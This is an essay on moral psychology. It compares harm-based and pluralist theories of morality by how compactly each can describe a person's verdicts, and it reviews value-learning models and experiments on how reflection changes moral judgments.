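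They also predict that people's concern with each of the seven kinds of cooperation will vary independently. *Mapping Morality with a Compass* (Curry, Jones Chesters and van Lissa, 2019) tests this with another questionnaire, and Curry and colleagues count the results as support for seven moral domains. The seven include kinship, bravery and property, which have no foundation of their own in moral foundations theory, but leave out care and purity, which do. Psychologists have now reported five, six and seven factors, each time using items written to measure that number of concerns.

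## How compact each theory is

A moral theory with one principle can need a longer description than a theory with six, if the one principle works only with many other assumptions. So psychologists who find five, six or seven moral concerns have not measured how complicated morality is. To compare theories by description length, we have to add the lengths of the rule, the information someone needs to apply it, and a list of corrections for the cases where it gives the wrong verdict. Statisticians compare models in much the same way.

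### A thousand acts

Suppose a woman has judged 1,000 acts and found half of them wrong, and we want the shortest message from which someone else could recover all her verdicts. The recipient already has a plain description of each act, in order. If we write 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong", we can list her verdicts in 1,000 bits without explaining any of them.

A harm monist's rule is that a person judges an act wrong if she sees enough harm in it. Suppose this rule takes 50 bits to write down. To apply it to 1,000 acts, the reader also has to know how harmful each act seemed to her. If the monist supplies a table with one bit per act, for "harmful enough" or "not harmful enough", the message grows to 1,050 bits. Listing her verdicts directly would take only 1,000 bits. The rule may be perfectly accurate, but it saves nothing, because the table already gives every verdict.

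Now suppose the monist can replace the table with a few assumptions about who is vulnerable, like those Womick and colleagues measured, and that these assumptions take 60 bits. The reader can use them to estimate how harmful each act seemed. The assumptions are rough, so 100 of the 1,000 predicted verdicts are wrong, and the message has to identify which ones.

A formula from information theory gives the length of the corrections. Reporting an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely events take more bits. If the rule is right 90% of the time, reporting a correct prediction takes 0.152 bits and reporting a wrong one takes 3.322. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per act, or 469 bits for 1,000 acts. The whole message is 50 + 60 + 469 = 579 bits.

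A pluralist describes six foundations in 200 bits and the weights this woman gives them in another 18, at three bits each. The foundations predict 95% of her verdicts correctly, so the corrections average 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits per act, or 286 bits in all. The whole message is 504 bits long.

| Description | Rule | Inputs | Corrections | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list of verdicts | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
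| Harm rule with a table of perceived harm | 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,050 |
| Harm rule with assumptions of vulnerability | 50 | 60 | 469 | 579 |
| Six foundations with weights | 200 | 18 | 286 | 504 |

I chose all of these figures for illustration, and they are no evidence that pluralism is true.

In the example, the theory with more principles gives the shorter description because it makes half as many mistakes. If the harm rule were right 93% of the time instead of 90%, its total would fall to 476 bits and it would give the shorter description. Rating studies cannot currently establish a ranking that depends on three percentage points of accuracy.

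The ranking also depends on how many acts there are. The harm rule takes a fixed 110 bits plus 0.469 bits per act, while the foundations take a fixed 218 bits plus 0.286 per act. The bare list is shortest for fewer than about 210 acts, the harm rule from there to about 590, and the foundations beyond that. People can judge an unlimited number of acts, so for a description of human values in general, the rate of mistakes matters far more than whether the rule takes 50 bits or 200.

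High accuracy is also unimpressive when most of the verdicts are the same. If only 100 of the 1,000 acts had seemed wrong to the woman, a reader who guessed "not wrong" every time would be right 90% of the time. The list of verdicts would compress to 469 bits without any moral theory, and both theories in the table would be longer.

The example favors the pluralist in one respect, because it assumes that 200 bits are enough for a reader to recognize disloyalty or impurity in any act. *Religion and Morality*, a paper that adopts moral foundations theory, states the five original foundations in five short principles, such as that people should reap what they sow. But its principle for purity is that immoral actions and contaminants can desecrate the body, which a reader can apply only if she already knows which actions are immoral. If the pluralist had to supply a table showing whether each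 act violated each of the six foundations, the table would take 6,000 bits. Pluralists can therefore hide most of a description in its inputs, as harm theorists can.

### Endless values from a few elements

Dyadic theorists claim that perceived harm can produce any number of values, as a plain sheet of origami paper can be folded into endless shapes, whereas foundations theorists propose only five or six. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that morality is compact. The same sheet can become a crane or a frog depending on how it is folded, so a description of the crane has to include the folds.

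How compactly a theory can reduce other wrongs to harm depends on how the elements of harm combine. The dyadic theorists' 1,500 kinds of wrong combine five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of act and fifteen kinds of patient. Suppose each agent has a score for how capable it is of intending things, each act a score for how damaging it is, and each patient a score for how vulnerable it is, and that condemnation depends only on these three scores. Then 40 scores, or 200 bits at five bits each, are enough to work out all 1,500 verdicts. But if each combination has its own verdict that can't be worked out from the scores, the description may need to list all 1,500.

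Dyadic theory predicts that moral judgment has a fairly short description, since it grades agents, patients and the causal links between them. But these scores would not distinguish a boxer's punch from a punch in a street fight, so the description would also need the rules of boxing, and every other norm of this kind would make it longer.

Critics complain that dyadic morality only replaces the question of why moral judgments differ with the question of why perceptions of harm differ. In terms of description length, this complaint is fair unless one belief about harm explains many judgments. Dyadic theorists cite the Hua of New Guinea, who believe that the blood of everyone in a community is intertwined, so a person who defiles his own body endangers the others. This belief shortens the description a great deal if it accounts for dozens of Hua rules, but not if it accounts for only one,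 since it is about as long as the rule itself.

Harm theorists can reasonably reply that people have beliefs about blood, souls and ancestors apart from any moral question, so a full description of their minds would include those beliefs anyway. A theory that derives taboos from them adds little to that description. But this works only if the beliefs come before the moral judgments. If people condemn an act first and then infer a victim, as in dyadic completion, the belief about the victim also has to be explained, and the theory again needs the table of perceived harm.

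Harm and wrongness ratings for purity scenarios correlate at .70, but this does not settle which theory is more compact. If both ratings follow a bell curve, knowing the harm rating saves about half a bit in describing the wrongness rating. Recording the harm rating itself can take up to 2.8 bits on a seven-point scale, so harm ratings save space only if we can predict them from something shorter. Researchers could test this by measuring people's beliefs about who can be hurt, using those beliefs to predict verdicts on acts left out of the measurement, and counting the mistakes.

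### Beal's objection to counting

In *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality*, Beal (2020) describes the debate between monists and pluralists as an argument over the number of "irreducible basic elements" and rejects its premise that moral values can explain the moral domain. Beal would explain that domain by ontological frames, which are roughly the ways a person understands what things are and what they are to her.

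Part of the argument is that defining morality by moral values is circular. Beal (2018) argues in *Raskolnikov's Confession* that psychologists define moral thinking as thinking about moral values and have never adequately explained what makes a value moral. This objection is stronger against foundations theorists than against harm theorists, who answer that a value becomes moral when people see a victim in its violation. That answer may be wrong, but it isn't circular as long as researchers can identify perceived victims without asking what is immoral.

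Beal also addresses where the complexity of moral thinking comes from. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov gives Sonya seven explanations of his murder, and she rejects them all. Beal thinks that all seven are true but incomplete, because Raskolnikov has attachments to different people and ideas, and each attachment makes different things matter. Someone may have responsibilities as a daughter, a soldier and a citizen, and which one is foremost in her mind depends on her mood and situation. According to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Special Collections*, Beal holds that how people frame the facts determines their judgments, and that this framing is largely independent of their values.

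Beal finds Haidt's case for several distinct values convincing but thinks it matters less than either side assumes. Beal argues that inner conflict would be normal "even if moral cognition were utterly monistic". A woman whose only moral concern was harm would still be torn if her brother had committed a crime, because she could see him either as her brother or as a danger to the neighbours.

In the example of the 1,000 acts, each act had one verdict. But *The polyphony principle*, a short commentary from 2022, argues that one action can support several positive and negative judgments without logical contradiction, depending on how a person frames the details. If so, a person has no single list of verdicts to compress. If she judged every act under two frames and reached a verdict in each, listing her verdicts would take 2,000 bits, and a theory that reproduced only one verdict per act would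 describe half of them.

Frames have the same weakness as perceived harm, though. If the only evidence that someone sees the flag as sacred rather than as a piece of cloth is that she condemns the man for burning it, then attributing that frame to her only restates her verdict. Frames shorten the description only if they are few, or if we can predict them from something else, such as her role or what she has just been thinking about.

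Beal and Gogia (2021), in *Cognition in moral space*, propose what they call a minimal model, which partly addresses this difficulty. In this model, people perceive objects along a few morally relevant dimensions, a personal threshold determines which objects count morally, and abstract moral values are side effects of this process. That sounds fairly compact, and not very different from the dyadic idea that people perceive minds along two dimensions. But the model takes as given how people place a flag, a brother or a stranger on its dimensions, and that process may contain most of the information.

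### Deriving values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx asks how an AI could learn human values when people care about far more than their behaviour can reveal. He calls this the value generalization problem. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would rather not find one there. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in their bedroom either. If values had no structure, nobody could predict the ones a person had never shown. He concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex.

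His explanation is that people value most things as means to others. They dislike scorpions in bedrooms because they value their health. He writes the value of an outcome o as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome for its own sake. The simple version of Impact(o, x) that he gives reduces to

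[P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

which is the change that o makes to the probability of x, multiplied by how much better it is to have x than not. The probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

He illustrates the idea with a woman named Miriam who gets a flu vaccine. She values avoiding flu at 100 points and believes the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 90% to 96%, so being vaccinated is worth 0.06 × 100 = 6 points to her. If she dislikes the injection itself by 2 points, r is −2 and the total is 4. If she believes she is already immune, she expects no benefit from the vaccine and the total is −2. An observer who knows her beliefs can also infer from her getting the injection that she wants to avoid flu.

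This is a convincing account of how to extend a short list of values into a long one. The formula fits on one line and gives a value for any outcome about which the person has beliefs, including catastrophes that have never happened. But it takes as given everything the person values for its own sake and her entire model of how the world works. A harm theorist could object that her model of the world would be part of any description of her mind. Taking her values as given is the more serious gap, because the thesis of complexity of value is about what people value for its own sake. Its defenders never denied that wanting a vaccine follows from wanting not to be ill.

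De Font-Reaulx lists fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger, a proof of Fermat's last theorem and goals by Liverpool among the things people value. The value of a scorpion-free bedroom clearly follows from something more basic, but the value of a goal by Liverpool does not obviously follow from anything else. He cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected value in a common currency of subjective value. A common currency would let people compare the survival of the tiger with a Liverpool goal, but it wouldn't show how many separate things people value.

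The prediction about Macron's cousin is also less revealing than it seems. De Font-Reaulx needs little extra information to make it because he is human and already has much the same intrinsic values and beliefs as the man he is predicting. In the same way, the short message "the same book again" is enough to convey a long book to someone who already has a copy.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that human values are concepts the brain forms by grouping together situations that have led to reward. People come to care about these concepts for their own sake, so means can turn into ends. A woman who takes up running for her health may come to love it, and still love it after her doctor tells her that it is ruining her knees. Her love of running no longer follows from her belief about health, so in de Font-Reaulx's formula it has become part of r. Sotala's starting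 point, the rewards that evolution built into humans and the emotions that go with them, might be compact. But working out what a particular adult values would also require knowing that person's history.

*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth* gives a philosophical reason to doubt that values fit together so neatly. It sets out the pluralist view that there are several irreducibly distinct values, that they are often incompatible, and that truths about what is valuable may therefore not form a coherent whole. This view concerns what is valuable, while de Font-Reaulx describes psychology, but it still bears on his formula, which adds everything up on one scale. If someone is torn between honesty and loyalty to a friend, and has no settled rate for trading one for the other, no set of numbers for r will reproduce her hesitation.

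### Learning how much other people count

De Font-Reaulx does not say how people acquire their basic values. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) model one part of that process, which is how people learn to weigh the interests of family, friends and strangers against one another. They assume a small set of abilities that could together solve this problem. The first is representing trade-offs in welfare as numbers. This representation is recursive, so a mother can give weight to her son's welfare, which may itself depend on how his friends are doing. The second is inferring other people's weights from what they do and say. The third is a set of "meta-values" that lead the learner to bring her weights into line with other people's weights and with her own attitudes.

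A learner of this kind needs only a limited number of judgments to acquire a moral theory that covers people she has never met and situations she has never seen. Kleiman-Weiner and his colleagues also use the model to explain why some moral changes take only a few generations and others take much longer. In a 2019 précis of his thesis, Kleiman-Weiner argues that nothing a child sees or hears is labelled as moral, so the mind has to distinguish what is moral by modelling other people's intentions, beliefs and desires. The model therefore assumes that the learner already has a great deal of psychology in place, as well as some notion of what welfare is.

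The method of inference shortens descriptions because members of a group resemble one another. In the invented example, six weights took 18 bits for one person, or 18,000 bits for a thousand people. If each person's weights were always within one step of her group's, each weight would have only three possible values, and six weights would take about 9.5 bits. Describing the thousand people would then take about 9,500 bits, plus 18 for the group's weights.

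In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk (2018) treat a dilemma with two options as a trade-off between a few abstract moral dimensions, each with a weight. They use this structure to infer both individual and group values from a small amount of noisy data. According to *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), they tested the model's predictions on data from the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

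These models are generators in the sense that they produce many verdicts from a few numbers. But the Moral Machine's dilemmas were built from a small number of features, such as how many people are in danger and how old they are, so it would be surprising if a small number of weights could not describe the answers. People had also already decided which dimensions matter and coded every dilemma accordingly, whereas moral questions about incest, flags and funerals do not come with their relevant features listed.

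Ramezani and Xu's Moral Association Graph is a simple model that judges the moral relevance of a concept from a network of words that people associate with one another. It competes with state-of-the-art language models on a broad set of tests, though it is much simpler. But the network comes from a large body of psychological data, and if people already associate "theft" with "wrong", the network already contains much of the moral information.

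### Imagined agreements

Another group of models derives verdicts from what people would agree to. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a computational model of reasoning from the question "What if everybody did that?" Suppose one angler takes more than his share from a well-stocked lake. He does no damage, but if everyone who wanted to did the same, there would soon be no fish. The model explains how an act that harms nobody can still be wrong.

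Universalization is a short rule that covers some harmless wrongs without appealing to purity or loyalty. A harm theorist can say that the future anglers are the victims, though the harm to them hasn't happened. To apply the rule, a person has to know how many others would like to do the same thing and what would happen if they did. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) describes it for this reason as probably slow and effortful.

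Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat universalization as one of several ways to approximate the agreement that the affected people would reach if they could bargain with unlimited time and information. Since they can't, people use substitutes that take less effort. They imagine the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone did the same, or follow a rule that earlier agreements produced. The paper proposes that AI systems do likewise, and draws on work in cognitive science suggesting that humans already do.

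One way to define the ideal is the Nash bargaining solution, the arrangement with the largest product of everyone's gains, where each gain is measured against what that person would get without an agreement. Suppose two neighbours share a garden. One plan gives them gains of 6 and 6, and another gives them 10 and 3. The second has the larger total, 13 against 12, but the first has the larger product, 36 against 30, so the first is the Nash solution. The formula favours even gains without a separate principle of fairness.

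An agent with limited resources then chooses the method with the highest expected result after subtracting the effort it takes. If imagining the whole negotiation would find the first plan with 10 units of effort, its net value is 26. If a rule of thumb would find the second plan with 1 unit of effort, its net value is 29, and the agent should follow the rule. This choice depends on arbitrary units, though. If we double the numbers for one neighbour's gains, the products become 72 and 60, and the net values become 62 and 59, so the agent should now imagine the negotiation. Doubling one person's scale never changes which plan has the largest product, but it can change which method has the highest net value. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making their framework precise.

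If people do think like this, moral judgment uses several processes but has a single standard. Although all the methods approximate the same agreement, an experimenter who found some people following rules and others imagining consequences might conclude that morality has no common source. The standard can be written in one line, but a description that reproduces people's judgments would also need to include the methods, the rules people have stored, and when they use each one.

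Like harm theorists, contractualists need to say who counts. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who explicitly limits his theory to what people owe one another. The man who burns his flag in the cellar seems to fall outside it, since nobody else is affected. A contractualist could include his case by supposing that his fellow citizens, in an imagined negotiation, would insist that nobody burn the flag even in private. But then the formula takes their loyalty to the flag as given, as one of its utilities.

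## What reflection does to moral judgments

Even with a complete account of how people judge now, we would not know what they would think after reflecting. Nobody can observe ideal reflection, but psychologists have studied ordinary reflection. They have given people arguments and time to consider them, distracted or hurried people as they made judgments, and compared people who are good at thinking problems through with people who are not.

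Reflection would support the idea that human values have a small core if it led people to drop concerns such as loyalty and purity and keep harm and perhaps fairness. If it only made people less severe about everything, a description of their values would be no shorter, since it would list the same concerns with smaller weights. Reflection might also change nothing, or add concerns.

### Two minutes with Julie and Mark

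In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported an experiment in which 142 volunteers at Harvard read about Julie and Mark, the siblings who have sex in secret, along with either a strong or a weak argument that what they did was acceptable. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which contraception had ruled out here. The weak one was that making love adds to the love in the world. The strength of the argument made no difference among people who answered straight away, but those given extra time to think found the strong argument more persuasive.

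If this is right, a good argument can weaken people's condemnation of a supposedly harmless act, provided they stop to consider it. But the effect was small (a partial eta squared of .04), and it did not appear in two larger replications.

In the first replication, described by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno read a translation of the story on their phones after lectures. They rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), either at once or after two minutes. The average rating was 0.15 of a point higher after the strong argument than after the weak one without the delay (2.52 against 2.37), and 0.14 higher with it (2.37 against 2.23). In the second replication, with 717 students, ratings were very slightly higher overall after the strong argument, whether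 or not people had time to reflect. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which reports both replications, concludes that the original effect either does not exist or depends on the sample or the setting.

Herec and his colleagues suspect that their students were less liberal than the Harvard volunteers and had firmer opinions about incest. They did not measure the students' politics, but 65% of them chose one of the two lowest points on the scale, so many had probably already made up their minds. Two minutes is little time to reconsider a long-held conviction. Neither argument addressed the doubts that Royzman, Kim and Leeman found when they asked participants whether they believed the story. A student who spent the two minutes wondering whether the siblings' relationship would survive might have become more sure that the siblings had done wrong.

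Other experiments have had more success changing judgments of harmless wrongs. Across five studies, psychologists gave some participants a distracting task or a strict time limit, and encouraged others to reflect, using either instructions or puzzles with counterintuitive answers. They found strong evidence that reflection makes people more tolerant of harmless violations. In another experiment with 236 people, encouraging participants to deliberate lowered condemnation overall, though people who trust their intuitions still judged unconventional acts more harshly than others did.

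So a little reflection may soften judgments of harmless wrongs, though apparently not reliably. It is harder to know whether the change would last. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* suggests testing this by asking people about the same dilemma on three occasions. If someone changes her answer the second time but does not keep the new answer the third time, she probably did not change it for a reason. The students in Brno each gave only one rating, so even a large effect of delay would not have shown that anyone had changed her mind for good.

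### Are reflective people more tolerant?

Researchers also compare people who habitually think things through with people who don't. The usual measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

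Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, gave the test to 572 Americans, who also judged a series of acts. For each act, participants imagined a country where everyone had agreed that it was fine, and said whether it would still be wrong for someone who grew up there. Following Turiel's distinction between morality and convention, the researchers took "still wrong" to mean that a participant saw the act as morally wrong rather than just a breach of custom.

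The last column of the table shows how each extra puzzle solved changed the odds of answering "still wrong", with age, sex, politics and attention to bodily feelings held constant.

| Act | Still wrong in the other country | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Selling fake concert tickets | 84% | 1.05 (not significant) |
| Keeping the cash from a rich man's lost wallet | 65% | 0.94 (not significant) |
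| A brother and sister kissing passionately in secret | 64% | 0.74 |
| Wearing pyjamas to the office | 20% | 0.71 |

Reflective people were as strict as anyone about fraud and theft but more likely to treat the kissing and the pyjamas as matters of custom, which is the clearest evidence that reflection goes with a narrower morality. Making some participants feel disgusted beforehand, with pictures of vomit or an unpleasant food, did not change this. In a second study of 126 people, the result for the kissing held after the researchers controlled for education and opinions about abortion and homosexuality. The result for the pyjamas did not, perhaps because few people in that sample thought the pyjamas were wrong everywhere.

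The narrowing was modest, however. At 0.74 times the odds for each puzzle solved, people who solved all three had about 40% of the odds of those who solved none. Given the overall figure of 64%, roughly 73% of people who solved no puzzles would say that the kissing was wrong even where everyone accepts it, compared with 52% of those who solved all three.

Royzman and colleagues think reflective people differ from others not in their values but in how well they set aside the rules they live under, much as they are better at setting aside the first answer to a puzzle. Someone who says that wearing pyjamas would be wrong even in a country where it is accepted may have failed to imagine that country. On this interpretation, two people with the same values can disagree because one applies them more carefully, and ideal reflection might remove many prohibitions without changing anyone's basic concerns.

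In the interviews in Philadelphia and Brazil, poorer participants were more likely than students at elite universities to treat harmless acts as moral wrongs. Royzman and his colleagues suggest that this difference, too, may have come partly from how people reasoned and not from which moral foundations they had. Their data give this limited support, since years of schooling did not correlate with judgments of the kissing in the second study.

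The wallet case is useful because keeping the money would do more good overall. The finder needs it and the owner hardly does, and all 18 students in a preliminary study agreed with this assessment. If reflection led people toward a single principle of doing the most good, reflective participants should have been noticeably more tolerant of the finder, but they weren't. The principle that remained after reflection looks more like a rule against taking other people's property.

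Comparisons of this kind also cannot show what happens to a person who reflects, because the people who solved the puzzles may have had different parents, friends and teachers from those who did not. Ideal reflection is a change within one person, so observing even a small part of it requires following the same people over time.

### Distracted and hurried judgments

Wright and Baril (2011), in *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, found that limiting people's ability to reflect narrowed conservatives' morality, the opposite of what we would expect if reflection narrows it. Conservatives gave less priority to loyalty, authority and purity when tasks drained their self-control or occupied their attention. Liberals did not become more like conservatives. Wright and Baril concluded that care and fairness come easily to everybody and that conservatives add the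 other concerns with some mental effort.

This result would be a problem for several theories. Moral foundations theory holds that loyalty, authority and purity begin in quick intuitions, so tired or distracted people should still have them. The finding that care comes first could support harm monism, but the result would also mean that thinking leads some people to more moral concerns, and ideal reflection might lead them to even more.

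The result has not held up well. *Are We at All Liberal at Heart?* (Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol, 2021) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,275 people in total, some of whom had to answer under time pressure. In the first, the time pressure worked as intended but had no effect on answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The researchers wondered whether participants already had settled opinions about such familiar items and could recall them without thinking, so they added short stories about particular wrongs to the second experiment. They again found no effect. Their combined analysis gave strong evidence that intuitive thinking has no effect on the foundations.

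A time limit differs from a distracting task, so this was not an exact repetition of the 2011 study. But Wright and Baril meant both of their methods to make people rely on intuition, as a time limit does. The much larger experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that neither hurrying people nor giving them more time changes how many moral concerns they report. The time allowed could still change how people see particular acts, as in the 2014 experiments where hurried participants were more likely to perceive victims.

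Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri claimed in 2013 that thinking abstractly leads people to give more weight to care and fairness, and less to loyalty, authority and purity, whatever their politics. If true, this would favour a narrower morality. They led some people to think abstractly and others concretely, which psychologists often do by asking one group why they would do something, such as looking after their health, and the other how they would do it. They suggested that abstract thinking brings people's core values to mind.

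Sinan Alper and Onurcan Yılmaz examined this claim in 2020. They also examined whether abstract thinking makes a person's moral attitudes more consistent with one another, which is a different effect. Becoming more consistent is closer to what Rawls meant by reaching reflective equilibrium, and a person can do it in favour of any of her concerns. A woman who values loyalty might notice that she excuses disloyalty in her friends and decide to be stricter with them. Thinking abstractly for a few minutes also gives people no new facts or arguments. It may only make general words such as "fairness" more attractive than particular duties to a family or a regiment. If so, it is unclear why we should trust abstract thinking over concrete thinking.

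### Cognitive ability

In a paper in the journal *Intelligence*, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates compared several predictions about intelligence and morality. Higher ability might strengthen every moral foundation, strengthen care and equality while weakening the others, weaken them all, or make no difference. Dolan (2025) reports in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that they gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 802 people in Britain, 463 of whom took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. They then repeated the study with 857 new participants, having registered their hypotheses in advance.

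In both samples, people who did better on the tests endorsed all six foundations less strongly, including care and equality. The associations were modest and similar for men and women. People with high verbal ability were especially likely to give purity a low score.

If this is what reflection does, it mostly weakens people's principles without reducing their number. The special result for purity slightly supports narrowing. But the lower scores may partly reflect how people answer questionnaires. People with less education are generally more likely to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, which raises all six scores, so able participants may have scored lower because they agreed less readily, not because they cared less. Including some items worded in the opposite direction would help separate these explanations.

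A larger study, of more than 15,000 Australian adults, had different results. Hedrih (2024), in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, reports that the more intelligent participants were more likely to endorse benevolence, universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and self-direction, and less likely to value tradition, conformity and security. That is closer to narrowing, although self-direction is about neither harm nor fairness. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because research on personal values usually measures how important one value is to a person relative to her others, so it cannot detect a fall in all of them at once.

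Neither study shows that intelligence itself changes people's values. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, reports that people with higher childhood intelligence scores tend to hold more socially progressive views as adults, but that this link depends heavily on whether they went to college. Intelligent people may therefore revise their values toward those of the ideas and people they encounter there. If they had spent those years in a seminary or an army, they might have reflected just as hard and moved in a different direction.

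### Adding up consequences

In Greene's dual-process model, quick automatic reactions produce judgments about rights and duties, while slow deliberate thinking produces judgments that weigh harms against benefits. For example, someone may automatically judge it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others, then decide after deliberating that five deaths are worse than one. If more thought always moved people this way, we might expect them to end up as utilitarians, who need only one principle to decide what to do.

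The first experiment in the 2012 paper seemed to support this. People who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test before considering such dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers than people who had not. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in FORRT's record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the result, and both failed.

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Psychologists had distracted people, tired them out, hurried or delayed them, or told them to think carefully, and then asked them about sacrificing some people to save others. The overall effect was in the direction that Greene's model predicts but was not statistically significant. The same was true for the subset of cases like the footbridge, which many psychologists consider the best test of the model.

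There is even some evidence that reflection makes people more attached to moral rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes research in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms, such as the norm against killing, while their sensitivity to consequences did not change. Having to give reasons may favour rules because they are easy to state and defend. The result may therefore reflect what people find justifiable more than what they would value after longer thought.

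Studies of individual differences also disagree about whether reasoning is linked to utilitarian answers. *Reasoning supports utilitarian resolutions to moral dilemmas across diverse measures* (2021) presents eight studies in favour of a link. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, found almost no correlation (−.02) between intelligence and utilitarian answers among 675 people.

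Gouiran and Cova, in *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, offer a convincing explanation for some of the positive results. Many researchers measure utilitarian judgment by asking whether it is permissible to sacrifice one person for several. A lenient person will tend to say yes because she thinks many things are permissible, but she might also say that refusing is permissible, whereas a utilitarian would think refusing is wrong. In two studies with 455 and 428 participants, Gouiran and Cova found that reflective people were more lenient in general, and that this leniency accounted for the link between reflection and supposedly utilitarian answers. So the reflective participants may have been applying the same principles as other participants, but less strictly.

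### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers reflect on moral questions for years, compared with minutes for the participants in these experiments. They know the arguments, including those against their own views, and have had time to revise their principles. If reflection tended to reduce morality to one principle, moral philosophers would be a good group in which to observe it.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of about 1,800 philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, shows no such convergence. About 31% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act matter. About 32% favoured deontology, which adds duties and rights that hold whatever the results, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Most thought it right to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but only 22% would push the man off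 the footbridge, and 56% would not. Many of them must know Singer's argument that the difference between these cases is morally irrelevant.

Many of the philosophers surveyed do not work on ethics. They are also a poor guide to what humanity would think, since they chose philosophy, mostly trained in similar departments, and can make careers by disagreeing with one another. Their division still counts against the idea that careful thought alone leads quickly to a simple theory. It is weaker evidence about what people would conclude if everyone knew all the relevant facts and could think for far longer than a career lasts.

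Philosophers' judgments are also less stable than we might expect of people with so much practice. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which people saw moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers about as much as others. In 2015 they found that philosophers were also no better than other academics at resisting the effects of wording, such as whether a description of a medical programme mentions the people it will save or the people who will die. Familiarity with the dilemmas did not help, and neither did a delay with encouragement to think about other ways of describing the case. The 2015 study had 2,686 participants, the most of any study that Rehren names among those that encouraged people to take their time.

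The 2012 study's more important result for reflective equilibrium is that the order of the dilemmas also influenced whether philosophers later accepted related general principles. Rawls recommends fitting principles to considered judgments, but here the arbitrary order of the cases had affected the judgments and, through them, the principles. A longer process might correct this by returning to the same cases in many different orders. If it did not, two people who started with the same values and reflected equally carefully could settle on different principles because they had seen the cases in a different order.

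## Whether idealized reflection would keep a compact core

No experiment can follow people through ideal reflection, so anyone who thinks it would leave them with simple values has to argue for it. An argument that starts from harm monism has three premises:

1. One compact process, the perception of harm, produces moral judgments.
2. Idealized reflection would keep this process and remove only distortions, such as false beliefs and prejudices.
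3. Little of what people value lies outside morality.

If all three premises are true, what people would value after ideal reflection has a compact source. But someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a 34% chance.

The evidence for the premise about perceived harm is mixed. Harm predicts most everyday condemnation, but it poorly predicts condemnation of incest and of eating a dead pet, and nobody has shown that people generally perceive harm before they condemn an act. Calling the process compact also ignores the information needed to describe who can be hurt and how.

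Even if people have several moral concerns, idealized reflection could still leave a compact core by removing all but one. Some utilitarians argue that it should. They can accept everything pluralists report about loyalty and purity, because they think people who understood where these concerns came from would have no reason to trust them.

### Debunking loyalty and taboo

In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane set out the general form of a debunking argument. The causal premise is that some process, such as natural selection, explains why people hold a belief. The second premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. If both premises are right, the belief is unjustified unless something else supports it.

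Many people believe that they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. Groups whose members stood by one another probably did better than other groups, so humans would have come to feel this way even if foreigners mattered just as much. Similarly, an aversion to incest would have spread because inbreeding produces sick children. People would feel it about Julie and Mark even if the siblings had done nothing wrong.

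Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer used this kind of argument in 2012 to defend utilitarianism. They proposed that an intuition is as reliable as it can be if it passes three tests: it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and nobody can plausibly explain it as the product of evolution or another process that does not track truth. In their view, the belief that people should favour themselves and their families fails the last test. They think a principle from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick passes all three, namely that everyone is bound to give another person's good as much weight as an equal good of their own. Natural selection would not be expected to favour creatures who help distant strangers as readily as their own children, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people grasp this principle by reason.

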